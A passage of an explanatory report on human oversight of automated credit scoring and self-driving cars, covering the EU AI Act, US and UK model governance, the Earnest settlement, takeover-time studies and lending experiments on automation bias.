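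The bank should also check whether the employee is free to disagree with the score. If a confirmation takes one click but a reversal requires a written report and a manager's signature, an employee with a target of 200 reviews an hour will rarely reverse anything. Managers can therefore make a review meaningless without telling employees to follow the score.

The Consumer Credit Directive avoids some of this difficulty because the applicant's right to a review does not depend on what happened before the refusal. But the bank could give her request to the same employee, who could review it as quickly as before. The directive calls for a human assessment without defining a good one, so national regulators and courts will have to decide how much attention she can expect.

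### Cost, consistency and who asks

Lenders argue that compulsory review makes small loans more expensive and decisions less consistent, because underwriters can disagree about a file that a model would score the same way each time. Human discretion also allows prejudice and may favor articulate applicants over those who write poorly. Consumer groups reply that the model is only as good as its data and that nobody should have to accept a life-changing refusal without a chance to put their case to a person.

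The strength of the cost argument depends on the kind of review. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applications a month and a full-time employee works 150 hours a month. Spending eight minutes on every refusal would require about nine employees. If only 3 per cent of refused applicants asked for a review and each review took half an hour, one employee could do the work. Confirming all the refusals at 200 an hour would take 50 hours, a third of one employee's time, but would probably help nobody.

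The cost argument is therefore persuasive against thoroughly reviewing every refusal but much weaker against review on request. The consistency argument is weaker when the problem is a wrong entry, because the model would have given the applicant 612 every time she applied. A lender can also limit the reviewer's discretion by asking for a written reason for each reversal and comparing decisions on similar files.

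Review on request still relies on the applicant to notice mistakes. People who are short of time, do not read the bank's language well or expect to be turned down are less likely to ask for a review. If many of the 9,700 who do not ask have mistakes in their files, even a good appeals process will not correct those mistakes.

A lender could add its own checks near the cut-off, where a small mistake can change the result. If 600 of the 10,000 refused applicants scored between 610 and 619, reviewing each application for eight minutes would take 80 hours a month. This check could have caught the phone bill without a request from the applicant. It would miss somebody who lost 100 points because the bureau had put a stranger's bankruptcy on their file, so the lender would also need to review a random sample of the lower scores.

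## Who inside a lender answers for the model?

A reviewer who corrects the record of one applicant's phone bill does not change the model. If the credit bureau is slow to record payments, the same mistake will affect thousands of other applicants, most of whom will never complain. Only the people who chose the data, set the cut-off of 620 and decide whether to keep using the model can prevent this.

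According to the European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), 92 per cent of EU banks use AI for some purpose. The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing a credit model between the firm that develops it and the bank that uses it. American supervisors rely on the bank's internal checks, while British supervisors can also hold individual managers responsible.

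### What the AI Act requires of the provider and the bank

Annex III, point 5(b), of the AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to assess people's creditworthiness or produce their credit score. Systems that detect financial fraud are exempt. The main duties for high-risk credit systems start in December 2027. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, already checks whether banks obey the Act's bans and transparency rules, according to banking.vision, a consultancy's website.

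A simple scorecard that adds fixed points for income and years in a job may not count as AI. The law firm Hogan Lovells says classification depends on the facts, and that doubts arise when a lender combines statistical techniques with automated inference or decision-making. It expects this uncertainty to lead banks to make cautious assumptions.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, notice when it behaves oddly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and stop the system. The provider of a credit model might show the underwriter which entries lowered a score and warn that the model is unreliable for people with less than a year of credit history. The provider can build such measures into the software or tell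 the bank to arrange them, for example by sending all applicants with short histories to an underwriter.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each loan. A bank could let the software refuse applicants automatically while analysts watch the overall results, provided that the analysts can intervene. The laws described in the previous section determine whether an applicant can obtain a human review.

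Under Article 26, the bank must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the bank has reason to think that the system endangers people's rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

Article 27 requires lenders to assess how a credit model will affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it, a duty that most private firms using high-risk systems do not have. The lender must describe how it will use the model, which groups it could harm, who will oversee it, and what the lender will do if something goes wrong. It then sends the results to the authority. The lender therefore makes its first assessment when it knows least about the model's effects. The Act requires it to update the assessment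 when circumstances change, but how well this works depends largely on whether anyone at the lender is responsible for noticing such changes.

### When a bank becomes the provider

A bank that builds a credit model and uses it under its own name is both the provider and the deployer. It must therefore design the system so that people can oversee it, and also assign people to do so.

Under Article 25, a bank that starts with another firm's AI system takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Suppose a bank licenses a general-purpose language model to summarise letters, and the lending team begins using it to rate applicants from their bank statements. The bank has then become the provider of a credit-scoring system, perhaps without its lawyers knowing.

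Moving the cut-off from 620 to 630 probably does not make the bank the provider if the original provider expected customers to choose their own cut-offs. Retraining the model on the bank's own loans might, because the original provider's tests would no longer apply to the model in use. For changes between these two, a bank may have to judge for itself, and a cautious bank will ask the provider first. If the bank does become the provider, the original provider must still cooperate and supply the information the bank needs to comply.

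Article 26 is harder to apply when a credit bureau runs its own model and sends the bank only a score. The bank relies on that score to decide who gets a loan, so excluding the bank would leave the article with little effect where lenders depend most on outside scores. One could object that the bank merely buys the score from a bureau that both develops and operates the system.

### Relying on the controls banks already have

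Banks had risk committees, internal auditors and lending rules long before the AI Act. The Act lets financial institutions meet some of its duties through the internal governance that financial law already requires. A bank that complies with those governance rules is treated as having met the deployer's duty to monitor the system. If the bank is also the provider, complying with the same rules satisfies most of the Act's quality management requirements. The Act has no similar provision for the duties to assign competent overseers and carry out an impact assessment.

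In November 2025, the EBA compared the Act with EU banking and payments law, focusing on creditworthiness and credit scoring. According to the law firm Linklaters, it told the European Commission that financial law already addressed key requirements of the Act. In its 2020 guidelines on loan origination, for example, the EBA already expected banks with automated credit models to guard against bias and to have procedures for overriding a model's output.

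Hogan Lovells reports that the EBA found no significant contradictions between the two sets of rules, but warns that complying with banking supervision does not automatically satisfy the Act. One reason is that banking rules mainly protect the bank and its depositors, whereas the Act also protects the applicant. A model that wrongly refuses 500 reliable borrowers a month costs the bank some profit but does not threaten its solvency, so the bank's risk committee might reasonably regard the model as safe.

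Existing controls may also be weaker in practice than on paper. Linklaters reports that the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, found that only a few firms had effectively adapted their data standards to AI models. But banks were listing their AI systems and assessing their own compliance with the Act.

### How American banks check their models

American supervisors expect banks to manage the risk of a faulty model much as they manage the risk of a bad loan. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explained how in guidance known as SR 11-7. Large banks built departments around it.

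Suppose a bank develops a new model for car loans. It enters the model in an inventory that records its purpose, owner and known weaknesses. A validator who did not build the model then examines its assumptions and data, and might test it on loans from a later year than those the developers used. After launch, analysts compare its predictions with what borrowers do. If the model predicted that 4 per cent of a group would default and 7 per cent did, the bank may need to adjust or replace it.

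The central idea is "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defined in 2011 as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator lacks the right incentives if their bonus rises with the number of loans, competence if they cannot follow the mathematics, and influence if the head of lending can ignore their critical report.

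On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the inventory, validation, monitoring and effective challenge, but is otherwise less demanding. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so a bank must set its own controls for them.

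The agencies also withdrew several related documents, including the OCC's 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The law firm Orrick points out in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old framework. Many banks will probably keep their model departments, because lending on a bad model loses them money whatever their examiners think. Checks that mainly benefit applicants have less commercial value and may be easier to cut.

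The revision also changes who appears to answer for models. SR 11-7 gave the board of directors ultimate responsibility for the bank's approach to model risk and let it delegate the work to senior managers. The new guidance never mentions a bank's board. It recommends that banks identify the individuals responsible for developing, validating and monitoring each model. Directors still have their general legal duties, but if a board has never discussed the bank's credit models, an examiner can no longer cite the model risk guidance against it.

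Canada has kept a broader approach. Its banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline expressly covers AI and machine learning and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, though a small lender with simple models can do less.

### Mistakes that repayment records miss

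A bank can compare predictions with repayments only for people who received a loan. If the model predicts that 15 per cent of applicants scoring between 600 and 619 would default, and the bank refuses them all, the bank never finds out whether the prediction was right. Analysts soon see the losses from a model that is too lenient, but a model that is too strict towards some group can refuse good borrowers for years while its monitoring reports show no problem.

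A bank can test the model's predictions by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it lends to 400 of them and 24 default, the true default rate is about 6 per cent and the model greatly overestimates their risk. The test costs money, and in the EU the Consumer Credit Directive may rule it out. A safer alternative is to check credit records a year later to see how refused applicants handled loans from other lenders. This misses applicants whom every lender refused, who may be the people the models treat most unfairly.

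The American guidance does not address this problem directly. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". It recommends that banks compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, but does not cover applicants whose outcomes nobody observes. Its definition of a model also excludes simple rules with no statistical theory behind them. A rule that excludes everyone who lacks a particular immigration status would fall outside the guidance, even if it led to more refusals than the score did.

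### The settlement with Earnest

State enforcement can reach lenders and practices that federal model guidance leaves out. On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company, over its models and the employees who could override them. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) described the company's human-based loan assessments as arbitrary. Earnest denied breaking the law, and no court ruled on the allegations.

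The settlement itself, the *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes how the overrides worked. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any departure from the model's recommendation. In practice, until 2018, underwriters could change both the decision and the interest rate on their own. They had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no policy on how to balance them and no established way to record exceptions. An underwriter could offer someone with a job at a top law firm a lower rate than the score indicated. Some applicants in similar financial circumstances received different outcomes.

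These underwriters had the override power that the AI Act requires, but were subject to hardly any controls on how they used it. The attorney general alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate their earlier decisions on refinancing. If so, the model could have kept applying an underwriter's preference for certain careers after that underwriter had left the company. A lender that trains a model on past human decisions should therefore check those decisions first.

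Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model gave weight to the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. According to the attorney general, this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, a separate rule automatically refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card (US permanent residence), before anyone assessed whether they could repay. Earnest allegedly never tested its models for unequal effects. Its policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion was fair, but the officer never received a certificate.

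Employees also had to explain refusals they could not understand. They chose reasons from a drop-down menu that sometimes omitted educational factors the models used, so an employee might select a different reason. When a later program failed to generate a specific reason, Earnest sent the case to an employee who could offer a plausible one but had no insight into why the model had refused the applicant.

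Earnest agreed to create an algorithmic oversight team with a chairperson responsible for its work. The company must keep an inventory of its models, test them every year for unfair effects, and ensure they are interpretable. It must also train underwriters in fair lending law, document their decisions and control their overrides. Unlike the federal guidance, the settlement covers automatic refusal rules, and a named employee must oversee them. After an initial review, Earnest must report to the attorney general every year for three years.

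These terms bind only Earnest, and much of the conduct was at least seven years old when the case ended. Part of the case relied on the view that a lender can break federal law through unequal effects alone, a view the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since moved to abandon. But the terms give other lenders a fairly specific list of what one enforcer considers adequate. The settlement released Earnest's officers and employees from the attorney general's civil claims over this conduct, so only the company had to answer for it.

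### Does a named manager answer for AI in Britain?

British financial regulators can hold senior managers personally accountable under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Each senior manager at a bank has a defined function and a statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulators can act against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach.

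No senior manager function is specifically for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks, told a parliamentary committee that they saw no need for one. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall first on the chief operations function, which usually covers technology, and on the chief risk officer. The PRA does expect a senior manager to take overall responsibility for model risk at banks that use their own approved models to calculate how much capital they need. That responsibility would normally cover an AI credit model along with the bank's other models.

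The head of consumer lending may also have to answer for the model. Suppose a bank's new model refuses many applicants because it misreads the income of self-employed people. The operations chief installed the system, the risk chief's staff validated it, and the lending chief chose the cut-off and received customer complaints. Addleshaw Goddard thinks it unlikely that the lending chief could avoid responsibility by blaming the other two.

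It is less clear what counts as reasonable steps. Addleshaw Goddard imagines a manager who approves an AI tool after good test results, knowing it has flaws nobody can fully remove. The tool cuts customers' waiting time from a month to two days and reaches the same result as before in 95 per cent of cases, but fails badly in the rest. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally to blame for approving the tool, but considers the point open to dispute.

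That defence seems reasonable for the original approval, but it weakens with time. In a business with 10,000 cases a month, 5 per cent is 500 customers harmed each month. A manager who learns of this in the first month and has done nothing by the sixth is no longer relying on good test results. Because the regime covers continuing breaches as well as new ones, the manager's record of what they knew and when could matter more than the approval document.

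In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm. On 19 October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). They cover customer protection, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, felt that the examples shed little light on what regulators expect, as Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reported. In November, the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The reminder leaves open how much they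 must do to meet those obligations.

The list of senior functions could still change. The first reforms to the regime, in April 2026, were largely procedural, but the FCA says a second phase will consider changing the functions themselves. A dedicated AI manager would give regulators one person to question. But a manager who could not change the cut-off or overrule the head of lending might become what researchers call a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

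### A bank that buys its score

Many lenders buy scores from a vendor instead of building their own models. Under a typical arrangement, the powers might look like this:

| Question | Vendor | Bank's managers | Underwriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the data behind the model? | All of it | What the contract provides | Only the applicant's file |
| Who can change the formula? | Yes | No, unless the contract allows adjustments | No |
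| Who can change the cut-off? | No | Yes | No |
| Who can stop the system? | Can withdraw the score from every customer | Can stop using it for the bank's loans | Can set aside one score, if bank policy allows |
| Who answers to the banking supervisor? | Usually not directly | Yes | Only through the bank |

Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications a month and normally refuses 3,000. In March the vendor updates its model to give more weight to unpaid phone bills, and refusals rise to 3,600. The underwriters don't notice, because the affected applicants now score below the band they review. The bank's analysts see the increase but not the reason for it. They ask the vendor, which replies that the weights are a trade secret.

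The American agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but the Federal Reserve still recommends that banks validate the models they buy, understand their design and monitor their results. A bank can do some of this without seeing the formula. It could run a vendor's new score on last year's loans and check whether it separates good borrowers from bad ones better than the old score did. In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system will have to supply instructions that explain the system's accuracy and limitations, which should give the bank more information for these checks.

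Lowering the cut-off until refusals return to 3,000 would not necessarily help the right people. Some applicants whom both versions rate poorly would now get loans, while someone who lost 40 points over an old phone bill might still be refused. A better remedy would be to have an underwriter review everyone refused because of the update. If the update only added refusals, there would be 600 such applicants a month, and reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take 200 hours. The bank can identify them only if it can still get the old score, so its contract must already guarantee access to that score and advance notice of updates.

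If loan refusals rise, the supervisor will ask the bank to explain why, not the vendor. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the government bring major AI and cloud companies under the regime for critical third parties, which lets financial regulators oversee important suppliers directly. This could help if one faulty update affected twenty banks at once, but a small credit-scoring firm would probably stay outside the regime.

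If the problem is serious, the bank can stop using the score altogether. Underwriters would then have to review all 10,000 applications, which at 20 minutes each would take about 3,300 hours a month. A bank with six underwriters, each working 150 hours a month, could decide only 2,700 applications. The manager with the authority to stop the system would have to choose between a score known to be faulty and a queue that grows by more than 7,000 people a month. A bank can avoid that choice by keeping an older model ready and testing it regularly.

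## How well do people supervise automated driving and lending?

Most of the duties described so far assume that the person responsible will notice a mistake and correct it in time. Psychologists and economists have tested this assumption in both sectors. In driving simulators, most people respond to a request to take over within a few seconds, but they may not yet understand the traffic around them. People who review a credit model's recommendations often do worse than the model alone, though they can improve on it if they have information about the borrower that the model lacks.

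### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead people to act on bad advice, as when an underwriter refuses an applicant because of a score that the bank statements contradict. It can also lead them to do nothing because the machine gave no warning, like a driver who sees brake lights ahead and waits for the car to slow down. Researchers have also documented the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

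In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua uses a formal model to argue that people have less reason to make an effort as the quality of an AI system rises. An excellent system with an inattentive reviewer may therefore produce worse results than a mediocre system with an alert one. Checking a good system rarely turns up a mistake. If a credit model makes one mistake in 500 files, an underwriter who spends eight minutes on each file will work for about 67 hours to find it.

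### Watching a car that drives itself

*Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes how people who leave a task to a machine for a long time pay less attention to it and lose track of what the system and its surroundings are doing. They may also become drowsy, and with enough disuse they lose the skill.

Merat and Louw also describe a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning. This could happen on a real road if the lane markings disappeared in a way the designers had not anticipated. Each participant completed one drive that represented level 2 and one that represented level 3. On both, they had to monitor the road and read the words on electronic signs above it. On the level 3 drive, they also had to search for arrows on a screen near the gear lever. After the automation failed, the cars left their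 lane significantly more often on the level 3 drive than on the level 2 drive, and the drivers took longer to regain control. Drivers' eyes also moved erratically after the level 3 failure, presumably because they were looking for information on both the road and the dashboard.

This result casts doubt on the German rule that a level 3 driver must take over without a request when the need is obvious, because a driver who is lawfully reading may be slow to notice even an obvious problem. The experiment may also overstate how well level 2 drivers supervise, because the signs gave them a reason to keep looking at the road. On a dull motorway, an owner has little reason to do so except the car's warnings.

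### How long it takes to take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after a takeover request or the appearance of a hazard. A car at 100 km/h covers about 76 metres in that time.

The averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the overall figure is of little use without the circumstances. Comparisons within the same study show more clearly what slows people down or speeds them up:

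| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device, compared with not using one | 1.33 seconds slower |
| A visual task with free hands, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed, compared with being alert and having no task | 1.19 seconds slower |
| A warning by sound, compared with a visual warning alone | 1.41 seconds faster |
| The second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
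| A long time available, compared with a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |

The figures for closed eyes and sound warnings each come from five or fewer studies. The large difference between handheld and hands-free tasks supports Britain's plan to allow films on the built-in screen but not phones. Vibration shortened the takeover time as much as sound did, which is useful for deaf drivers. The faster second takeover suggests practice helps, although the benefit could fade if months pass between real requests.

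Drivers at level 2 took over in 2.14 seconds on average, compared with 2.80 seconds at level 3 and above. We would expect this if level 2 drivers were watching the road, but people in a simulator know that someone is observing them and probably expect something to go wrong. When participants could anticipate the request to take over, they responded about half a second sooner. An owner whose car has driven without trouble for a year has less reason to expect a failure.

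A slow takeover can still be a good one. Drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds to take over in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. In one study, drivers given a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds. They may have been able to respond sooner but used the extra time to finish what they were doing or look around. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review in which drivers with more time took over later but also took over better.

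### Holding the wheel and understanding the road

A driver who receives a takeover request has to notice it, work out what is happening, choose a response, move their hands and feet into position and act. A startled driver can grab the wheel before working out what is happening. On a motorway with roadworks ahead, a driver might be holding the wheel after 2.7 seconds without having noticed the motorcycle in the next lane. Researchers timing the takeover would record it as fast even if the driver then steered into the motorcycle.

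Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang (2020), noted in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the meta-analysis covered how quickly drivers took over, not how well. They added that averages hide the drivers who took much longer, and that collisions come from those extreme cases.

Slow responses matter even when the average driver takes over quickly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that takeover times in one situation average 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 2 drivers in 100 would need more than 7 seconds, and about 3 in 1,000 would need more than 10. If a country's cars issued 10,000 transition demands a day, around 27 drivers would miss a ten-second limit, and their cars would have to stop safely without them.

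Earlier reviews cited by Zhang and colleagues judged that less than 7 seconds was too little time for a fully distracted driver to take over, and that 10 seconds seemed adequate. This lends some support to the ten-second minimum in UN Regulation 157. But only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed used a real car, and their search ended in December 2018.

### Bankers with a biased adviser

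Lending reviewers usually have more time than drivers, which may help them catch more mistakes. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers would correct a model that discriminates. For the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023, about half from banking and the rest from human resources.

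The bankers' task was based on a game that 528 members of the public had played earlier. Each player borrowed 100 tokens, worth about €4.30, and invested them in a project that returned 300. Players could then repay any amount up to 300, and repaid 108 on average. The bankers saw 12 pairs of these borrowers and chose one from each pair to lend to. They knew each borrower's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on what one of their chosen borrowers had repaid. The human resources staff similarly chose whom to hire for a mental arithmetic task.

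The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups. The first decided without help, the second received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the third received recommendations from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

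Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic model, which discriminated, as the fair one. Without a model, they had favoured women somewhat. This preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic model also led participants to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not remove their nationality bias.

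But the participants often went against the models' advice. When a model rated one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

People can largely ignore a model and still discriminate because of it, since even weak advice changes the totals if it always pushes in the same direction. For example, suppose reviewers make 1,000 choices between a man and a woman, and would choose the woman 520 times without help. If the model changes just 50 of those choices from the woman to the man, the reviewers choose the woman 470 times. They now favour men, even though they ignored most of the advice.

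The experiment used small sums and a game, and the bankers could not ask a borrower for documents or an explanation. In a real bank, they might take more care, but they would also have to satisfy an employer. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model. The research centre's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), calls for a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system that addresses the biases of both people and models.

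### Better than people alone, worse than the model

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested how accurately people predict loan defaults. Their March 2019 experiment involved 732 members of the public, recruited through an online work platform. Each participant judged 40 real loans from the American company Lending Club, rating the chance of default from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and earned more for better predictions.

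The researchers graded each prediction with a Brier score, which is 1 minus the square of the error. Someone who gave a borrower a 30 per cent chance of default would score 0.91 if the borrower repaid and 0.51 if the borrower defaulted. A perfect prediction scores 1. These were some of the average scores:

| Who made the prediction | Average score |
|---|---|
| Participants who saw only the loan details | 0.757 |
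| Participants who saw the model's prediction and then learned the outcome of each loan | 0.779 |
| Participants who saw the model's prediction | 0.802 |
| Participants who made their own prediction, then saw the model's and could revise | 0.813 |
| The model alone | 0.823 |

The model's advice helped people, but no group did as well as the model. The differences look small partly because defaults are hard to predict. About 26 per cent of the loans ended in default, so someone who answered "30 per cent" for every loan would have scored about 0.806, slightly better than the average for participants who saw the model's prediction before giving their own.

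Participants also had trouble telling when to trust the model. In most groups, they relied on it no more when its predictions were good than when they were bad. The exception was a group that saw which features of the loan had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Even so, this group was not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the prediction. In two groups, the more confident participants did worse.

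Learning whether loans had been repaid made participants' predictions less accurate. A loan is either repaid or not, and after seeing the first result many participants began to answer 0 or 100 per cent. A lender that wants its underwriters to learn from experience should perhaps show them results for groups of similar loans, so that one surprising default does not distort their judgement.

These participants were not loan officers. They also saw the same seven facts that the model used, such as income and credit score, so they had little chance of improving on it. An underwriter who can call an employer or ask about a missed payment has a better chance of doing so.

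### Lenders who know their customers

Costello, Down and Mehta's *Machine plus man* (2020) reports a field experiment that gave lenders a way to use such knowledge. The lenders were companies that sell goods to other businesses and let them pay later. Each used a scoring service that recommended a credit limit for every customer. The detailed figures come from an earlier draft, *Machine + Man* (2019), which covers 428 lenders and nearly 500,000 borrowers.

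At the end of November 2018, about half of the lenders, chosen at random, received an on-screen slider that started at the recommended limit. They could move it up or down to reflect what they knew about a customer. The other lenders saw only the recommendation, though some could depart from it within their employer's rules. Over the next two months, lenders with the slider had a 13 per cent larger reduction in late payments. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, without increasing their total lending.

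The improvement came mainly from private companies that had no social media accounts. The model did as well without the slider for listed companies and for private companies with accounts, presumably because it already had enough information about them. Among customers who bought from many suppliers, the slider made late payment worse. But orders grew much more at the lenders that had the slider, so these lenders may have knowingly accepted riskier customers to win sales.

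The results call for caution because two months is a short time to judge credit and Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board, as the draft discloses. *Technology is changing lending*, a published discussion of the experiment, also points out that lenders changed the limits most for newer clients, about whom they should have had less private knowledge. The slider might therefore have worked partly by drawing attention to credit limits. Costello and colleagues reply in the draft that lenders investigate new customers thoroughly, while the model has little payment history for them. The experiment cannot fully separate these two plausible explanations.

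Other evidence suggests that people help most when they intervene selectively. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment with loan evaluators who used a model that was already very accurate. Showing them the model's reasons did not make them disagree with it much more often, but their disagreements were more often right. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Evaluators who disagreed too often made the results worse. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explained that the gains came from a small number of cases in which evaluators noticed that the model's reasons seemed to contradict one another.

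### Why the findings differ

The most important difference is what the reviewer knows. Green and Chen's participants had no information that the model lacked, while a supplier may know that a small customer has just won a large order. Likewise, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that loan officers at a small-business lender added more profit to the model's recommendations when they used more "soft" information, the kind that is hard to put into a database. The lender, in Zhejiang, China, had used only people until 2020 and only AI from 2021 to mid-2023, according to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation of the study. It then brought loan officers back to make decisions with the model's advice. Similarly, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve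 radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did.

More information does not help if the reviewer has a reason to misuse it. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams studied 140,000 car loan applications that a lender had randomly assigned to people or software. The software's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit and defaulted 6.8 per cent less often. The gap was widest for complex loans and where an underwriter's interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's, as they might if a bonus depended on the number of loans approved. In the published version of the paper, people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. A bank that approves easy applications automatically and sends the difficult ones to an underwriter may therefore be using people where they do worst compared with software. However, the experiment did not test people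 who could see the software's advice.

Feedback is also harder to get in lending than in driving. A driver who brakes too late finds out at once, but an underwriter may wait a year to learn whether a borrower will default, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that without feedback they could not judge their own performance or the model's.

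Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2*, found that evaluators at a large Asian microloan company made better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. Reviewers need time to read all of that, but the lending experiments varied what reviewers saw and could do, not how long they had. They therefore don't show how quickly performance falls as a bank raises the number of files per hour.

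### The arithmetic of overriding

A simple calculation shows why a reviewer who catches most mistakes can still do harm. Suppose that a model gets a share *e* of cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *h* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *f* of the right ones by overriding them. Review then reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Take 1,000 loan decisions and an underwriter who corrects 60 per cent of the wrong ones and spoils 15 per cent of the right ones. If the model is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, the underwriter fixes 120 of the 200 mistakes and creates 120 new ones among the 800 correct decisions, so the review achieves nothing. With better models, the same underwriter does harm:

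| Share of decisions the model gets wrong | Mistakes fixed | Mistakes created | Net effect | Share of right decisions the underwriter can spoil before review does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 120 | None | 15% |
| 10% | 60 | 135 | 75 more mistakes | 6.7% |
| 5% | 30 | About 142 | About 112 more mistakes | 3.2% |
| 1% | 6 | About 148 | About 142 more mistakes | 0.6% |

A bank that replaces the worst of these models with one wrong in 5 per cent of cases would expect mistakes to fall from 200 to 50. If its underwriters keep correcting wrong decisions and spoiling right ones at the same rates as before, it will have about 162. In practice, they would probably override a better model less often, so they would spoil a smaller share of right decisions (*f*), but they might also correct a smaller share of wrong ones (*h*). An underwriter who corrects 40 per cent of the wrong decisions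 and spoils 2 per cent of the right ones would fix 20 mistakes and create 19.

The bank can make human review more useful by sending underwriters only the cases in which the model is most likely to be wrong. If 30 per cent of the decisions in that group are wrong and an underwriter corrects 60 per cent of them, she can spoil up to about 26 per cent of the right ones before she adds more errors than she removes. But the car loan experiment suggests that people also make more mistakes with difficult applications. The bank therefore has to measure how often underwriters correct wrong decisions and spoil right ones in the group it refers, because figures from easy applications would be misleading.

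The calculation gives all mistakes equal weight, though they are seldom equally serious. With the 5 per cent model, the review is still worthwhile if fixing a mistake does nearly five times as much good as creating one does harm. A lender may lose thousands of euros on a bad loan but only a few hundred in profit by refusing a good one. The applicant may think the refusal is the worse mistake if it leaves them without a car to drive to work, and the calculation cannot determine whose losses should count.

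In driving, the harms from missed and unnecessary interventions are even more unequal. Hardly anyone would object to a driver who braked unnecessarily 142 times but prevented 30 serious crashes, provided the braking was gentle and nobody was close behind. A rate of unnecessary intervention that would be harmful at a bank can therefore be acceptable in a car. But some interventions are themselves dangerous, such as suddenly turning the wheel when the car is already avoiding an obstacle.

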